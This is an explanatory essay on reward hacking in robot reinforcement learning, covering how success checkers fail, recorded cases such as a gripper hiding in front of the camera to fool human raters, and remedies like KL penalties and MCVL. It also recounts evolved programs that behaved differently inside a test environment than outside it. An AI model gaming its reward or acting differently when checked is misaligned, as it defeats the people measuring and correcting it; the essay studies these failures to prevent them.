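In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, attribute this to people watching from a single viewpoint. Without a good sense of depth, the viewers couldn't tell a gripper around the object from one in front of it.

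The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Dharna and colleagues don't say whether the robot was simulated, but it probably was, since Christiano and colleagues describe their robot tasks as simulated locomotion. The same problem could easily happen with a real camera. As with the tilted peg, the robot's position hid the evidence that it had failed, so the people judging it mainly needed a better view.

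### Fixed rules on sensor readings

A fixed rule uses sensor readings to label a trial a success or a failure, as QT-Opt's comparison of camera images did. A rule can also measure by how much a trial met or missed a requirement. If a peg must go at least 20 millimetres deep, a depth of 22 millimetres gives a margin of +2 and a depth of 15 gives −5.

A rule takes little computation, always gives the same result for the same readings and is easy for an engineer to inspect. But it depends on those readings being accurate. If the robot estimates the peg's depth from the height of the gripper, a peg that slides up between the fingers can appear to be in the hole when it is resting on the rim. Using several sensors helps if they don't fail together, which is presumably why ENPIRE's pin check doesn't rely on the camera alone.

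A second check can also catch failures that the first one misses. Suppose the arm nudges each peg sideways after the camera has passed it, and a loose peg resists the nudge only 30% of the time. If the errors of the two checks are independent, together they pass 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of failures after a tilted grasp. The measured success rate of the tilted grasp with a gentle push is then about 0.34, and the arm goes back to grasping straight. The nudge makes each trial longer, and some properly seated pegs may fail it.

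### Trained models and the policy's own signals

A classifier such as the one in HIL-SERL learns from examples to decide whether a task is done. A progress estimator gives a number during the trial, such as the percentage of the task completed. These models can score every moment of thousands of trials, and a general model may work on tasks that nobody has written a rule for. But their accuracy depends on how closely a new trial resembles their training data.

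The easiest signals to obtain come from the robot's own policy or from a model that predicts what will happen next. SAFE trains a small predictor on the policy's internal activity to warn of a coming failure. Other methods measure how uncertain the policy is or how familiar a planned action looks. Wan and colleagues warn that these signals describe the model rather than the task, so a failure that looks familiar can get a high score. For example, if the peg arm has practised tilted grasps thousands of times, a tilted grasp will look familiar and can score high even if it makes the task fail.

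The survey compares all these checkers on availability and credibility. A checker is more available when its verdict takes fewer resources to produce, comes earlier in a trial and can be repeated more often. Credibility is how strongly a high score indicates success at the task.

| Checker | Availability | What its credibility depends on |
|---|---|---|
| People | Slow and expensive | A clear view and consistent judgment |
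| Fixed rules | Cheap once the sensors supply the facts | A rule and readings that match the task |
| Trained models | Cheap, with scores throughout a trial | Accuracy on new robots and behaviour |
| The policy's own signals | Almost free, sometimes before the robot acts | A link between the model's confidence and real success |

In their survey, Wan and colleagues conclude that credibility tends to fall as availability rises. They base this judgment on a comparison of many methods and did not measure a correlation. Fixed rules are a partial exception, since an exact goal predicate in a simulator is easy to obtain and is reliable as a test of the final state. On a physical robot, such a rule is harder to apply because sensors must supply the same facts.

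### RoboReward: scoring a recording from 1 to 5

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models can replace human judges. A model takes the instruction and a video of the whole trial as input and outputs a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

To train such a model, the researchers needed failures, but large robot datasets contain mostly successful demonstrations. They created failures from successful videos in two ways. They changed the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos off early, so that the robot appeared to stop partway through the task. In addition, they used recordings of real successes and failures that people had scored.

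This produced 45,072 training examples and, after a person had checked each one, 2,831 test examples from 14 types of robot. The test measure was mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted score $\hat r_i$ and the correct score $r_i$:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat r_i-r_i|$$

Lee and colleagues compared 22 models available by the end of 2025, including two of their own. Their larger model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest error at 0.665 points. GPT-5 mini came next at 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained specifically for robotics, had an error of 0.906. The worst model had an error of 1.607. RoboReward 8B's error was 0.1 on one set of pick-and-place recordings but about 1.4 on a set with a two-armed robot.

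A checker's average error doesn't measure how often it passes a failed attempt. An average error of 0.665 could mean that two-thirds of the scores are one point off, or that one score in six is four points off, such as a 5 for a complete failure. A checker with the rarer but larger errors could be much more dangerous as a source of reward.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 made some large scoring errors. It gave 5 out of 5 to a trial in which the robot was supposed to open a drawer but left it closed. When the researchers asked it to describe the video, the model described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling, which had not happened. It gave only 2 to a trial in which the robot successfully opened a drawer, and 5 to one in which the robot was still holding a toy monkey above the towel instead of placing it there as instructed.

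The researchers then trained a real robot arm with three sources of reward. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move the monkey | Open the drawer |
|---|---:|---:|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboReward closes much of the gap to human rewards. Its improvement over Gemini is fairly clear, at 3.1 standard errors on the monkey task and 2.5 on the drawer. The remaining gap to human rewards is less certain, at 1.7 standard errors on the monkey task and less on the drawer. Still, on the monkey task, replacing the judge while keeping the same learning algorithm took the robot from almost no improvement to succeeding half the time.

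### RARM: rewarding only confident progress

A progress estimator can do harm if it rewards trials that merely look promising. To try to prevent this, *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives no reward when the estimate is uncertain.

Their model compares short video clips. They trained it on ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, with no robot data. It learned to give high similarity scores to clips from the same part of a video and low scores to clips from other parts, other videos or the same part played backwards. For a new task, it needs one successful demonstration and works as follows:

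1. The computer divides the demonstration into overlapping clips and numbers them from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. These numbers represent progress.
2. As the robot practises, the computer finds the demonstration clip that best matches the last few frames.
3. If the match is too weak, the progress estimate stays where it was. The threshold for each clip depends on how strongly it matches the demonstration's own clips.
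4. The robot receives a reward of 1 only if a confident match puts it further along than ever before in that trial.

A robot therefore can't collect reward by waiting in one place or repeatedly returning to it. But the peg arm could receive reward for a failed insertion if the camera image closely resembled the end of the demonstration.

Yang and colleagues tested the rewards on a real two-armed robot that started with π0, a VLA. They compared RARM with a simple reward for success and with RoboMeter, another progress model. These are the successes in 30 attempts after 90 training trials:

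| Task | Before training | Success reward | RoboMeter | RARM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over a container | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

The results for shirt folding are the most convincing. Complete folds were so rare early on that the robot learned little from a reward for success, while RARM could also reward partial folds. On the eraser task, RARM's lead was only 1.5 standard errors. On the container task, the robot did much worse with RoboMeter's unreliable progress rewards than with a plain reward for success.

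Yang and colleagues compare the rewards for one successful and one failed attempt at folding, but don't report a false-pass rate. RARM gave the failed attempt half as much reward as the successful one, while the other models gave it 82% to 97% as much. Without the confidence threshold, RARM gave the failed attempt almost twice as much reward as the successful one. A failed attempt may deserve some reward for partial progress, so the ideal figure isn't necessarily zero. One pair of recordings also can't show how often the model makes mistakes.

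The model also relies on ordinary camera images, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge may not show small but important changes in contact, force or grip. With RARM, an operator still recorded whether each real trial succeeded or failed.

### Why accuracy on recordings isn't enough

An engineer would naturally test a checker on recordings with known outcomes. Suppose the peg arm has 1,000 recordings, all with gentle pushes, and the grasp is straight in 950 and tilted in 50. About 45 of the tilted attempts fail, and the checker passes about 40 of those failures. It is still right about 96% of the time. Even its overall false-pass rate is only 17%, because most of the recorded failures follow a straight grasp.

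If the arm then trains with this checker, it learns to tilt the peg every time. In its next 1,000 trials, about 900 attempts fail and the checker passes 810 of them. The checker hasn't changed, but its accuracy has fallen from 96% to 19%. The basic mechanism of reward hacking is that training moves the robot towards behaviour with a high measured reward, including any behaviour that the checker wrongly passes.

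This seems to conflict with a result from Lee and colleagues. In three simulated tasks, they found a strong correlation (0.83) between a reward model's accuracy on recordings and the success of the policies trained with it, and they concluded that this accuracy is a useful guide to how well a robot will learn.

Accuracy can help an engineer choose among models, because better models tend to make fewer mistakes of every kind. But a correlation across models doesn't show that any particular model is free of errors a robot can exploit. The peg checker, for example, had excellent average accuracy because its worst errors were rare in the recordings.

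Wan and colleagues describe three ways in which researchers validate checkers:

- **Agreement with a reference.** Researchers compare the checker's verdicts with human labels or another reference on a fixed set of recordings. This is quick, but the reference can be wrong, a small set leaves a lot of uncertainty, and the result may not apply to other kinds of recordings. One checker's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real videos and videos generated by an AI model.
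- **The policy it trains.** Researchers train a robot with the checker and measure how much the robot improves. This is closer to what they care about, but it costs a training run. The final measurement also has to come from a better source than the same checker, or the tilted peg arm would appear to succeed 91% of the time.
- **Behaviour under optimisation.** Researchers look for attempts that score highly without succeeding, either by searching for them directly or by examining what the robot learns. This is the most relevant test for a checker that supplies rewards, and Wan and colleagues report that robotics has barely developed it.

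### Tests that would catch the tilted peg

The simplest test is to have people label trials from the beginning and end of training in the same way, then compare the checker's errors in the two sets. For the peg arm, ten trials from the end would be enough to reveal the problem, because the checker would pass about nine of them, while a person looking into the hole would find the peg there in about one.

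Another test uses a panel of checkers that played no part in training. At regular intervals, the panel scores the trials that the training checker passed, and the researchers record how many it rejects. They can also compare how much the two scores have risen since training began:

$$\text{confirmed share of the gain}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{training checker}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the panel confirms the whole improvement, and 0 means it confirms none. The coin-tossing peg arm starts with a measured return of 0.685 and ends at 0.91, a gain of 0.225. If the panel sees the hole and judges correctly, it gives the arm 0.325 at the start and 0.1 at the end, a loss of 0.225. The ratio is then −1, so the arm got worse by as much as it appeared to improve. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting both changes as well as the ratio, because the ratio becomes unstable when the measured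 gain is small.

The panel must have different weaknesses from the training checker. Five models that all use images from the same blocked camera could easily give the same wrong result, that the peg is in. A force sensor or a camera on the other side of the hole would be more useful than a fifth model.

Engineers can also search for false passes before training starts. For the peg arm, they could place pegs beside the hole, across the rim and behind the gripper, then see which ones the checker accepts. This can reveal weaknesses that are rare in ordinary recordings, but it can't show that none remain.

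These tests are still needed when a system has a statistical safety margin. Some systems set the threshold for a verdict so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit on trials with known outcomes. The guarantee applies to later trials only if they come from the same distribution, and training changes that distribution. If engineers retrain the checker on the failures it missed and the robot keeps learning, the robot's behaviour will change again, so they have to repeat the measurement after each round.

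## Why unintended strategies arise, and recorded cases

The peg arm was reward hacking when it learned to tilt the peg because the camera couldn't see the hole. Reward hacking means earning high measured reward by behaviour that doesn't achieve what the designer intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by turning the block upside down instead of stacking it.

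### What counts as reward hacking

Several other things can look like reward hacking in a video. Comparing the reward with the outcome usually separates them:

| | Measured reward | Intended outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to learn | Low | Not achieved |
| Welcome surprise | High | Achieved in an unexpected way |
| Simulator error | High in simulation, low on a real robot | Not achieved |
| Reward hacking | High | Not achieved |

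An ordinary failure earns little reward, so the engineer can see it in the training records. Examples are an arm that jams the peg and one that learns to do nothing. Doing nothing earns 0 when another policy would earn 0.7, so the reward ranks the two policies correctly, but the arm hasn't found the better one.

The AIBO's learned trot was a welcome surprise because the dogs really did walk faster with it. A more famous example is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, who recalls that Go players thought the operator might have misplaced the stone. Only the play that followed showed that the strange-looking move was brilliant and not a mistake.

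Krakovna and colleagues place welcome surprises and hacks on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to separate them. That seems right for a task such as "walk naturally", where the designer never decided exactly what would count as natural. The lack of an objective test is less of a problem when the task is to insert a peg, which is either in the hole or not.

Simulator errors are harder to classify. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated two-legged robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They count this as specification gaming because the designer's assumptions about physics are part of the task description. Engineers still have a practical reason to distinguish simulator errors from faulty reward formulas. Training on a real robot will discourage a behaviour that depends on faulty physics, because the behaviour will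 earn little reward there, but it won't correct a faulty reward formula.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, use a stricter definition. A change from policy $\pi$ to policy $\pi'$ counts as reward hacking only if

$$J_R(\pi')>J_R(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{R^*}(\pi')<J_{R^*}(\pi)$$

where $R$ is the measured reward and $R^*$ is the intended one. This is easy to test when both rewards are known, but it leaves out some obvious cases. An untrained arm that never stacks the Lego blocks and then learns to flip one is no worse at stacking than before.

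### The argument

The case for expecting reward hacking has four premises:

1. Training makes behaviour more likely if it earns more measured reward.
2. Some behaviour earns high measured reward without achieving the intended outcome.
3. Exploration reaches that behaviour.
4. The behaviour earns more than the alternatives that the robot has found.

If all four are true, the robot will tend to learn the unintended behaviour. The claim about training is true almost by definition, since every update described so far uses the measured reward. Real algorithms do this imperfectly, so a weak one may miss an intricate exploit that a strong one would find. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that getting the reward right can matter more as algorithms improve.

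### Why measured and intended rewards disagree

Designers often leave things out of rewards, but there is also a mathematical reason to expect the written reward to disagree with the intended one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a pair of rewards unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected return under one while lowering it under the other. They prove that if the robot may use any policy, including randomized ones, a pair can be unhackable only in two trivial cases: one of the rewards gives every policy the same return, or the two rank all policies identically.

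The reason is that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Each reward therefore has one direction of change in those frequencies that raises its return fastest. Let $a$ be this direction for the measured reward and $b$ the direction for the intended one, both with length 1. If the policy moves a little way in the direction $a-b$, the two returns change in proportion to

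$$a\cdot(a-b)=1-a\cdot b\qquad\text{and}\qquad b\cdot(a-b)=a\cdot b-1$$

Unless $a$ and $b$ are the same, $a\cdot b$ is less than 1, so the measured return rises and the intended return falls.

Suppose a hard push does 0.3 worth of damage, but the engineer sets the force penalty at 0.2. An arm that always tilts the peg and pushes gently gets a return of 0.1 under both the engineer's reward and the true reward. If it instead pushes hard every time and grasps the peg straight in one trial out of ten, its measured return rises to 0.15 while its true return falls to 0.05, which makes the two rewards hackable.

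But this error does no harm if training finishes. The straight grasp with the gentle push has the highest return under both penalties, at 0.7, so a successful learner ends up choosing it under either one. The theorem shows that some harmful change exists, but not that training will make that change or that the loss will be large.

It also depends on which policies the robot can use. If the peg arm had to stick to one of its four combinations, switching to one with a higher measured return would never lower the true return. As Opryshko and colleagues summarise the result, preventing reward hacking requires restricting the set of policies or controlling the optimisation. Several of the remedies below do one or the other.

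### How training finds rare hacks

A hack that the robot never tries can't affect what it learns. It would be reassuring if hard-to-find hacks were therefore harmless, but Opryshko and colleagues' experiments suggest otherwise. They added false rewards to three standard simulated tasks:

| Task | What triggers the false reward |
|---|---|
| Reacher, a jointed arm | The arm stays in one small region for 15 consecutive frames, which presses a hidden button worth 50 |
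| Ant, a four-legged robot | High contact force together with forward speed, as if a motion sensor had overloaded |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | A low front end together with high speed, as if an optical speed sensor had failed |

Random movements are unlikely to trigger any of these, but TD3, a standard algorithm that learns action values, still ended up hacking the reward in these tasks. The researchers ran each experiment ten times and scored the policies separately on a measure that left out the false reward.

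Learning the intended task probably helped the robots find some of the hacks. A randomly twitching ant doesn't move fast enough to overload its sensor, but an ant that has learned to run might. The policy rarely triggered the false reward before training and triggered it more often as it improved. Testing the reward with random movements or an early policy could easily miss a problem like this.

More trials also make a robot more likely to find a hack. If a hack happens by chance in one trial out of 1,000, a real arm has about a 5% chance of finding it in 50 trials. Morgenstein usually trains walking policies with about 4,000 simulated robots at once, which would find the same hack about four times in every round of trials. Algorithms such as TD3 store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, so a single large reward can influence many updates.

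### When the hack pays more

A hack that earns less reward than the intended behaviour may be only a temporary problem. One example is the tilted grasp when fewer than two-thirds of the failures hidden from the camera are counted as successes.

However, a robot may learn an easy hack even when the intended task has a higher reward, because what it learns depends on which action earns more at its current skill level. Suppose a finished stack of Lego blocks earns a reward of 1 and a flipped block earns 0.5. An arm that stacks successfully nine times out of ten earns 0.9 on average from trying to stack, so it should stack. An untrained arm that succeeds once in 20 attempts earns 0.05 on average from trying to stack and 0.5 from flipping, so it learns to flip. It then gets less practice at stacking and may never improve enough to switch.

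### Hacking without intention

A robot can learn behavior that people often describe as cheating without intending to deceive anyone. For example, Krakovna and colleagues write that the gripper that hovered in front of the camera "learned to fool" its human evaluator. Gripper positions that hid the gap happened to get better judgments, and training made those positions more likely, using an update that didn't refer to the evaluator or the evaluator's beliefs.

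Much simpler systems can produce the same kind of result. The AIBO search changed only twelve numbers. If a faulty timer had made a certain crouch look fast, the search would have moved the numbers towards that crouch. Karl Sims's simulated evolution of 1994 was meant to produce creatures that walked or crawled to a target, but it produced tall, rigid creatures that reached the target by falling over. A robot controlled by a language model might in principle plan how to pass a test, but such planning isn't needed to explain any of the robot cases here.

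### Recorded cases

The clearest cases on physical robots are old or poorly documented, and most of the others come from simulation:

| Robot | Setting | What the reward measured | What the robot did | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego Mindstorms robot | Physical | Staying on a marked path | Went back and forth on the straight first stretch | Extra reward for driving forwards |
| Robot vacuum (unverified) | Physical | Speed, minus bumper contacts | Drove backwards, where it had no bumpers | None reported |
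| Arm with Lego blocks | Simulated | Height of the red block's bottom face | Turned the block over | A fuller description of a stack |
| Two-legged walker | Simulated | Progress in walking | Hooked its legs together and slid | None reported |
| Walking robots | Simulated | Penalties larger than rewards | Touched the ground early to end the trial | A bonus for staying up |
| Navigating legged robots | Trained in simulation | Reaching a goal before time ran out | Threw their bodies into the goal area | A countdown clock among the inputs |
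| Humanoid on an obstacle course | Trained in simulation | Movement, with a large penalty for falling | Took constant small stutter steps | Imitation of recorded motion, in other work |
| Menlo's carton robot | Simulated | Being near the carton | Parked beside it | Rewards for stages of the task |

In *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew (2004) reports running a learning algorithm called Sarsa on a small robot. Sarsa resembles Q-learning, but its updates use the next action the robot actually takes rather than the best one available. According to later accounts of the path-following experiment, the robot could go forwards, left or right, and its designer expected it to follow the path around the bends. But the robot could zigzag slowly backwards by alternating two combinations of these actions, which let it collect reward on the straight part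 indefinitely without risking a bend.

The obvious fix was to reward the robot for its position along the path, but its sensors were too limited to measure that. The designer had to add a reward for moving forwards instead.

The robot vacuum story is weak evidence. It circulates as a short first-person quotation from someone who connected a neural network to a Roomba, rewarded speed and punished bumper contacts. The explanation is plausible, but the quotation comes with no measurements or recordings.

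The fix for the navigating robots' diving left the reward unchanged. Morgenstein explains that the policies had no input showing how much time remained, so diving at the goal was a sensible way to avoid arriving late. Adding a clock to their inputs let them walk there steadily. The humanoid's stutter steps are a milder case, since it did stay upright and cross the obstacles. Morgenstein suggests that the heavy penalty for falling taught it to keep taking small steps to steady itself.

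Few task rewards account for hardware wear, so it is a likely source of further cases in physical robots. The Atari-playing robot earned game points while its jerky movements wore out the joystick. This may not have been reward hacking, though, because the jerks may have come from exploration or a partly trained policy rather than from learning that they raised the score.

### How common is reward hacking?

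Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of such behaviour by 2020 and called it common. Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them new and told by the researchers involved. They say the collection shows that unexpected behaviour is common.

A collection like this can show that reward hacking happens, how it happens and how varied it is, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many projects the cases were drawn from. Twenty-six cases would be 2.6% of 1,000 projects but 0.026% of 100,000. Selection could also bias the count in either direction, because researchers like to retell funny failures, but most people who find a mistake in their reward probably fix it without writing it up.

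Dharna and colleagues mostly chose behaviour that appeared while researchers were trying to do something else, rather than in staged tests. This makes the anecdotes better evidence that hacking arises in ordinary work, but they still don't show how often it does. The rate can't be estimated from Opryshko and colleagues' experiments either, because the researchers chose or built all seven tasks to contain a hack.

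*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites two 2023 papers, by Booth and colleagues and by Knox and colleagues, as showing that current methods of reward design may frequently produce errors in the reward. But an error becomes a hack only if the robot finds it and can gain reward by exploiting it. The best available figure on hacking by robots probably comes from the humanoid tasks in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, where raters judged all nine of the high-scoring policies unnatural. Nine policies on one benchmark is a very small sample, though, and a robot that moves unnaturally may still complete its task.

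Real robots run far fewer trials than simulated ones, and fewer people train them, so the small number of cases recorded on real robots doesn't show that they are safer.

### Revising the reward

Most of the fixes in the table change the reward, which is the most direct remedy because it removes the mismatch that the robot exploited. For the Lego task, Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Smith and colleagues stopped their robot dog from diving by changing how they measured speed.

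The evidence for this remedy consists of before-and-after stories, but they are convincing because each fix removes the reward for a specific behaviour. The remedy can work, but the designer has to notice the hack first. Each revision also requires another training run and may create a new hack, as happened repeatedly with Menlo's carton robot. When a shaping reward causes the problem, as with the bicycle that rode in circles, a potential-based reward spares the designer from having to find each exploit separately.

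Designers can also train a reward model on human judgments, since people often find it easier to recognise success than to define it. The robot can then exploit errors in that model. Krakovna and colleagues note that further feedback can correct exploits as the robot finds them, but someone still has to notice them.

### Staying close to demonstrated behaviour

Instead of correcting the reward, an engineer can limit how far the policy moves from behaviour that is known to be safe. The learner then raises

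$$F(\pi)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the safe policy, $D$ measures how differently the two policies behave, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large when the new policy often does something that the safe one rarely does.

Suppose the peg arm trains with the blocked camera, and its demonstrator grasps straight in 90% of trials and pushes hard in half. The demonstrator's true return is 0.545. If we treat each of the four combinations as a single choice, the best policy for each $\lambda$ is easy to calculate:

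| $\lambda$ | Trials with the tilted grasp and gentle push | True return |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | 0.100 |
| 0.05 | 88% | 0.172 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.409 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 0.543 |
| Very large | 5% | 0.545 |

A strong penalty prevents most of the harm, but it also prevents the arm from learning anything useful. No value of $\lambda$ gets the true return above 0.546, although 0.7 is possible.

If the demonstrator never tilts the peg, however, the penalty for tilting is infinite, and even with $\lambda=0.05$ the arm pushes gently 98% of the time and earns a return of 0.70. So this remedy works well when the hack differs much more from the demonstrations than the improvement does.

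Opryshko and colleagues tested how often that is the case in four gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of squares. The safe policy came from versions of the worlds without the hack. In each of ten runs, they checked whether any $\lambda$ ranked the intended policy above both the safe policy and the hack. They repeated this with two measures of difference and two ways of making the policies random:

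| Gridworld | Runs in which some $\lambda$ worked |
|---|---:|
| Box Moving | 0–60% |
| Absent Supervisor | 40–100% |
| Tomato Watering | 0–30% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, the robot should collect diamonds, which give a reward of 1 per step, and avoid rocks, which give -1. A switch changes the measured reward for rocks to 10. Using the switch and collecting rocks yields so much more measured reward than collecting diamonds that a penalty strong enough to prevent it also prevents the robot from improving.

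These are toy worlds, and the researchers were arguing for a rival method. Real demonstrations may also cover useful behaviour much better than their safe policies did. ENPIRE's agents had success with this approach on the pin task, but they weren't testing whether it prevents hacks. The drawback is clearer, since in Opryshko and colleagues' three control tasks, a policy that stopped learning after its initial training did substantially worse than one that continued with the true reward.

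### Stopping early

Stopping training early has a similar effect, because a policy that has trained only briefly is still close to where it started. In the peg example, an arm that starts from the demonstrator's policy and trains with an idealised method, the natural policy gradient, passes through the same policies listed in the table on $\lambda$, from the bottom row to the top. Stopping early therefore can't get it above 0.546 either.

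Early stopping helps more when the robot learns the intended task first and finds the hack later, as the running ant may have done. It takes no extra computation, but the measured reward keeps rising when the hack begins, so the engineer needs another measure to know when to stop.

It also conflicts with Morgenstein's advice to keep training after the total reward levels off. The small penalties for rough movement don't have much influence until the value function has learned to predict the large task rewards. A policy whose training stops when the task succeeds may therefore be too jerky for a real robot.

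### Checking each experience before learning from it

Opryshko and colleagues propose a different kind of control, which they call modification-considering value learning (MCVL). It adds a check to an algorithm such as TD3, so that the robot doesn't learn from experience that would lead it towards a hack:

1. The learner starts with data that contain no hacks. It uses them to train a value function and a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action.
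2. When a new step brings a reward that the model didn't predict, the computer makes two temporary copies of the learner. It trains one with the new step and the other without it.
3. The computer tries out both of the resulting policies and scores them with the current reward model and value function.
4. If the policy trained with the new step scores lower, the computer discards the step and restarts the trial. Otherwise, the learner keeps it.

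Suppose the peg arm has an accurate reward model, learned from trials with a clear view of the hole. The arm then tilts the peg and misses, but receives a reward of 1 because the camera is blocked. A copy trained on this step tilts the peg more often. The reward model still predicts a reward of about 0.1 for a tilted grasp and 0.7 for a straight one, so the copy scores lower and the computer discards the step.

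The comparison has to look more than one update ahead. When the researchers compared policies before and after a single update, the check didn't reliably prevent hacking, because by the time the policy visibly changed, the reward model and value function had already learned to predict high reward for the hack. Replacing suspicious rewards with a large punishment worked less well than discarding the steps that earned them, because the punishment discouraged the temporary copies from showing what the hack would lead to.

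MCVL performed about as well as a learner trained on the true reward in all seven tasks, three with simulated robots and four in gridworlds. Much of the benefit may come from the clean starting data. A simpler version, which dropped the check and used a reward model that never changed after the initial data, matched the true-reward learner in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly where the reward model contained errors. In one run with the ant, the policy learned to exploit such errors, and its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while the ant's real performance collapsed.

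The researchers also prove a guarantee. If each score is within $\epsilon$ of the true return, the check rejects any step that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$. When the computer can try out the policies without error, the size of $\epsilon$ is at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R+\gamma^n\,\epsilon_Q$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps in each tryout, and $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_Q$ are the largest errors of the reward model and the value function. Small errors add up quickly. With $\gamma=0.99$, 50 steps and a reward error of only 0.01 per step, $2\epsilon$ is 0.79 even if the value function is perfect. The peg arm loses 0.6 through the hack, so this guarantee wouldn't rule out the hack. In practice the check should do better than the guarantee, because the same errors affect both scores and partly cancel.

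There are several obstacles to using MCVL on a real robot. In most of the experiments, the computer tried out the two policies in the simulator itself. A real robot would need extra trials, some with a policy that might be hacking, or a learned model good enough to rank the two policies. The check made training the simulated robots take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. It will also accept a hack that the starting data already reward, and Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that it wouldn't stop a boat in a racing game from circling to collect the same bonuses. The check could also discard genuine successes, for example if a new gripper made tilted grasps work but the reward model had been trained with the old one.

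### Human supervision

A person beside the robot can stop it when it starts doing something odd, even if they hadn't predicted the hack. Human corrections made a big difference in some of HIL-SERL's tests, but those tests didn't measure reward hacking. People can also give false rewards themselves, as in the case of the gripper in front of the camera.

Watching every trial takes a lot of human time, so Saunders and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained a network on human examples to do it instead. One test used the video game Road Runner, in which learners tend to get killed near the end of the first level because repeating it earns points. The network had to block the actions that led to this. It missed some of them in the top right corner of the screen, and the learner learned to keep getting killed there.

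### A success measure kept out of training

The last remedy is to judge the robot by something it never trains on, such as a second camera or a person who opens the fixture to check inside. In Opryshko and colleagues' experiments, this kind of separate measure exposed the hacks, since the policies looked successful by measured return alone. On a real robot, such a check requires extra sensors or human time.

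A measure separate from the reward detects a hack without preventing it, and it stays separate only if engineers use it sparingly. In a 2011 experiment with self-copying computer programs, researchers tested each mutation in a separate environment and rejected any that sped up reproduction. Because this test affected which programs survived, programs evolved that held back their reproduction in the test environment and reproduced quickly outside it.

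Engineers can weaken a robot test in a similar way by using it to choose between policies. Suppose they train ten policies that each succeed 80% of the time, test each one in 20 trials and keep the one with the highest score. That score has about a 51% chance of being 95% or more, even though the chosen policy is no better than the others. They can correct for this luck by testing the chosen policy in new trials.
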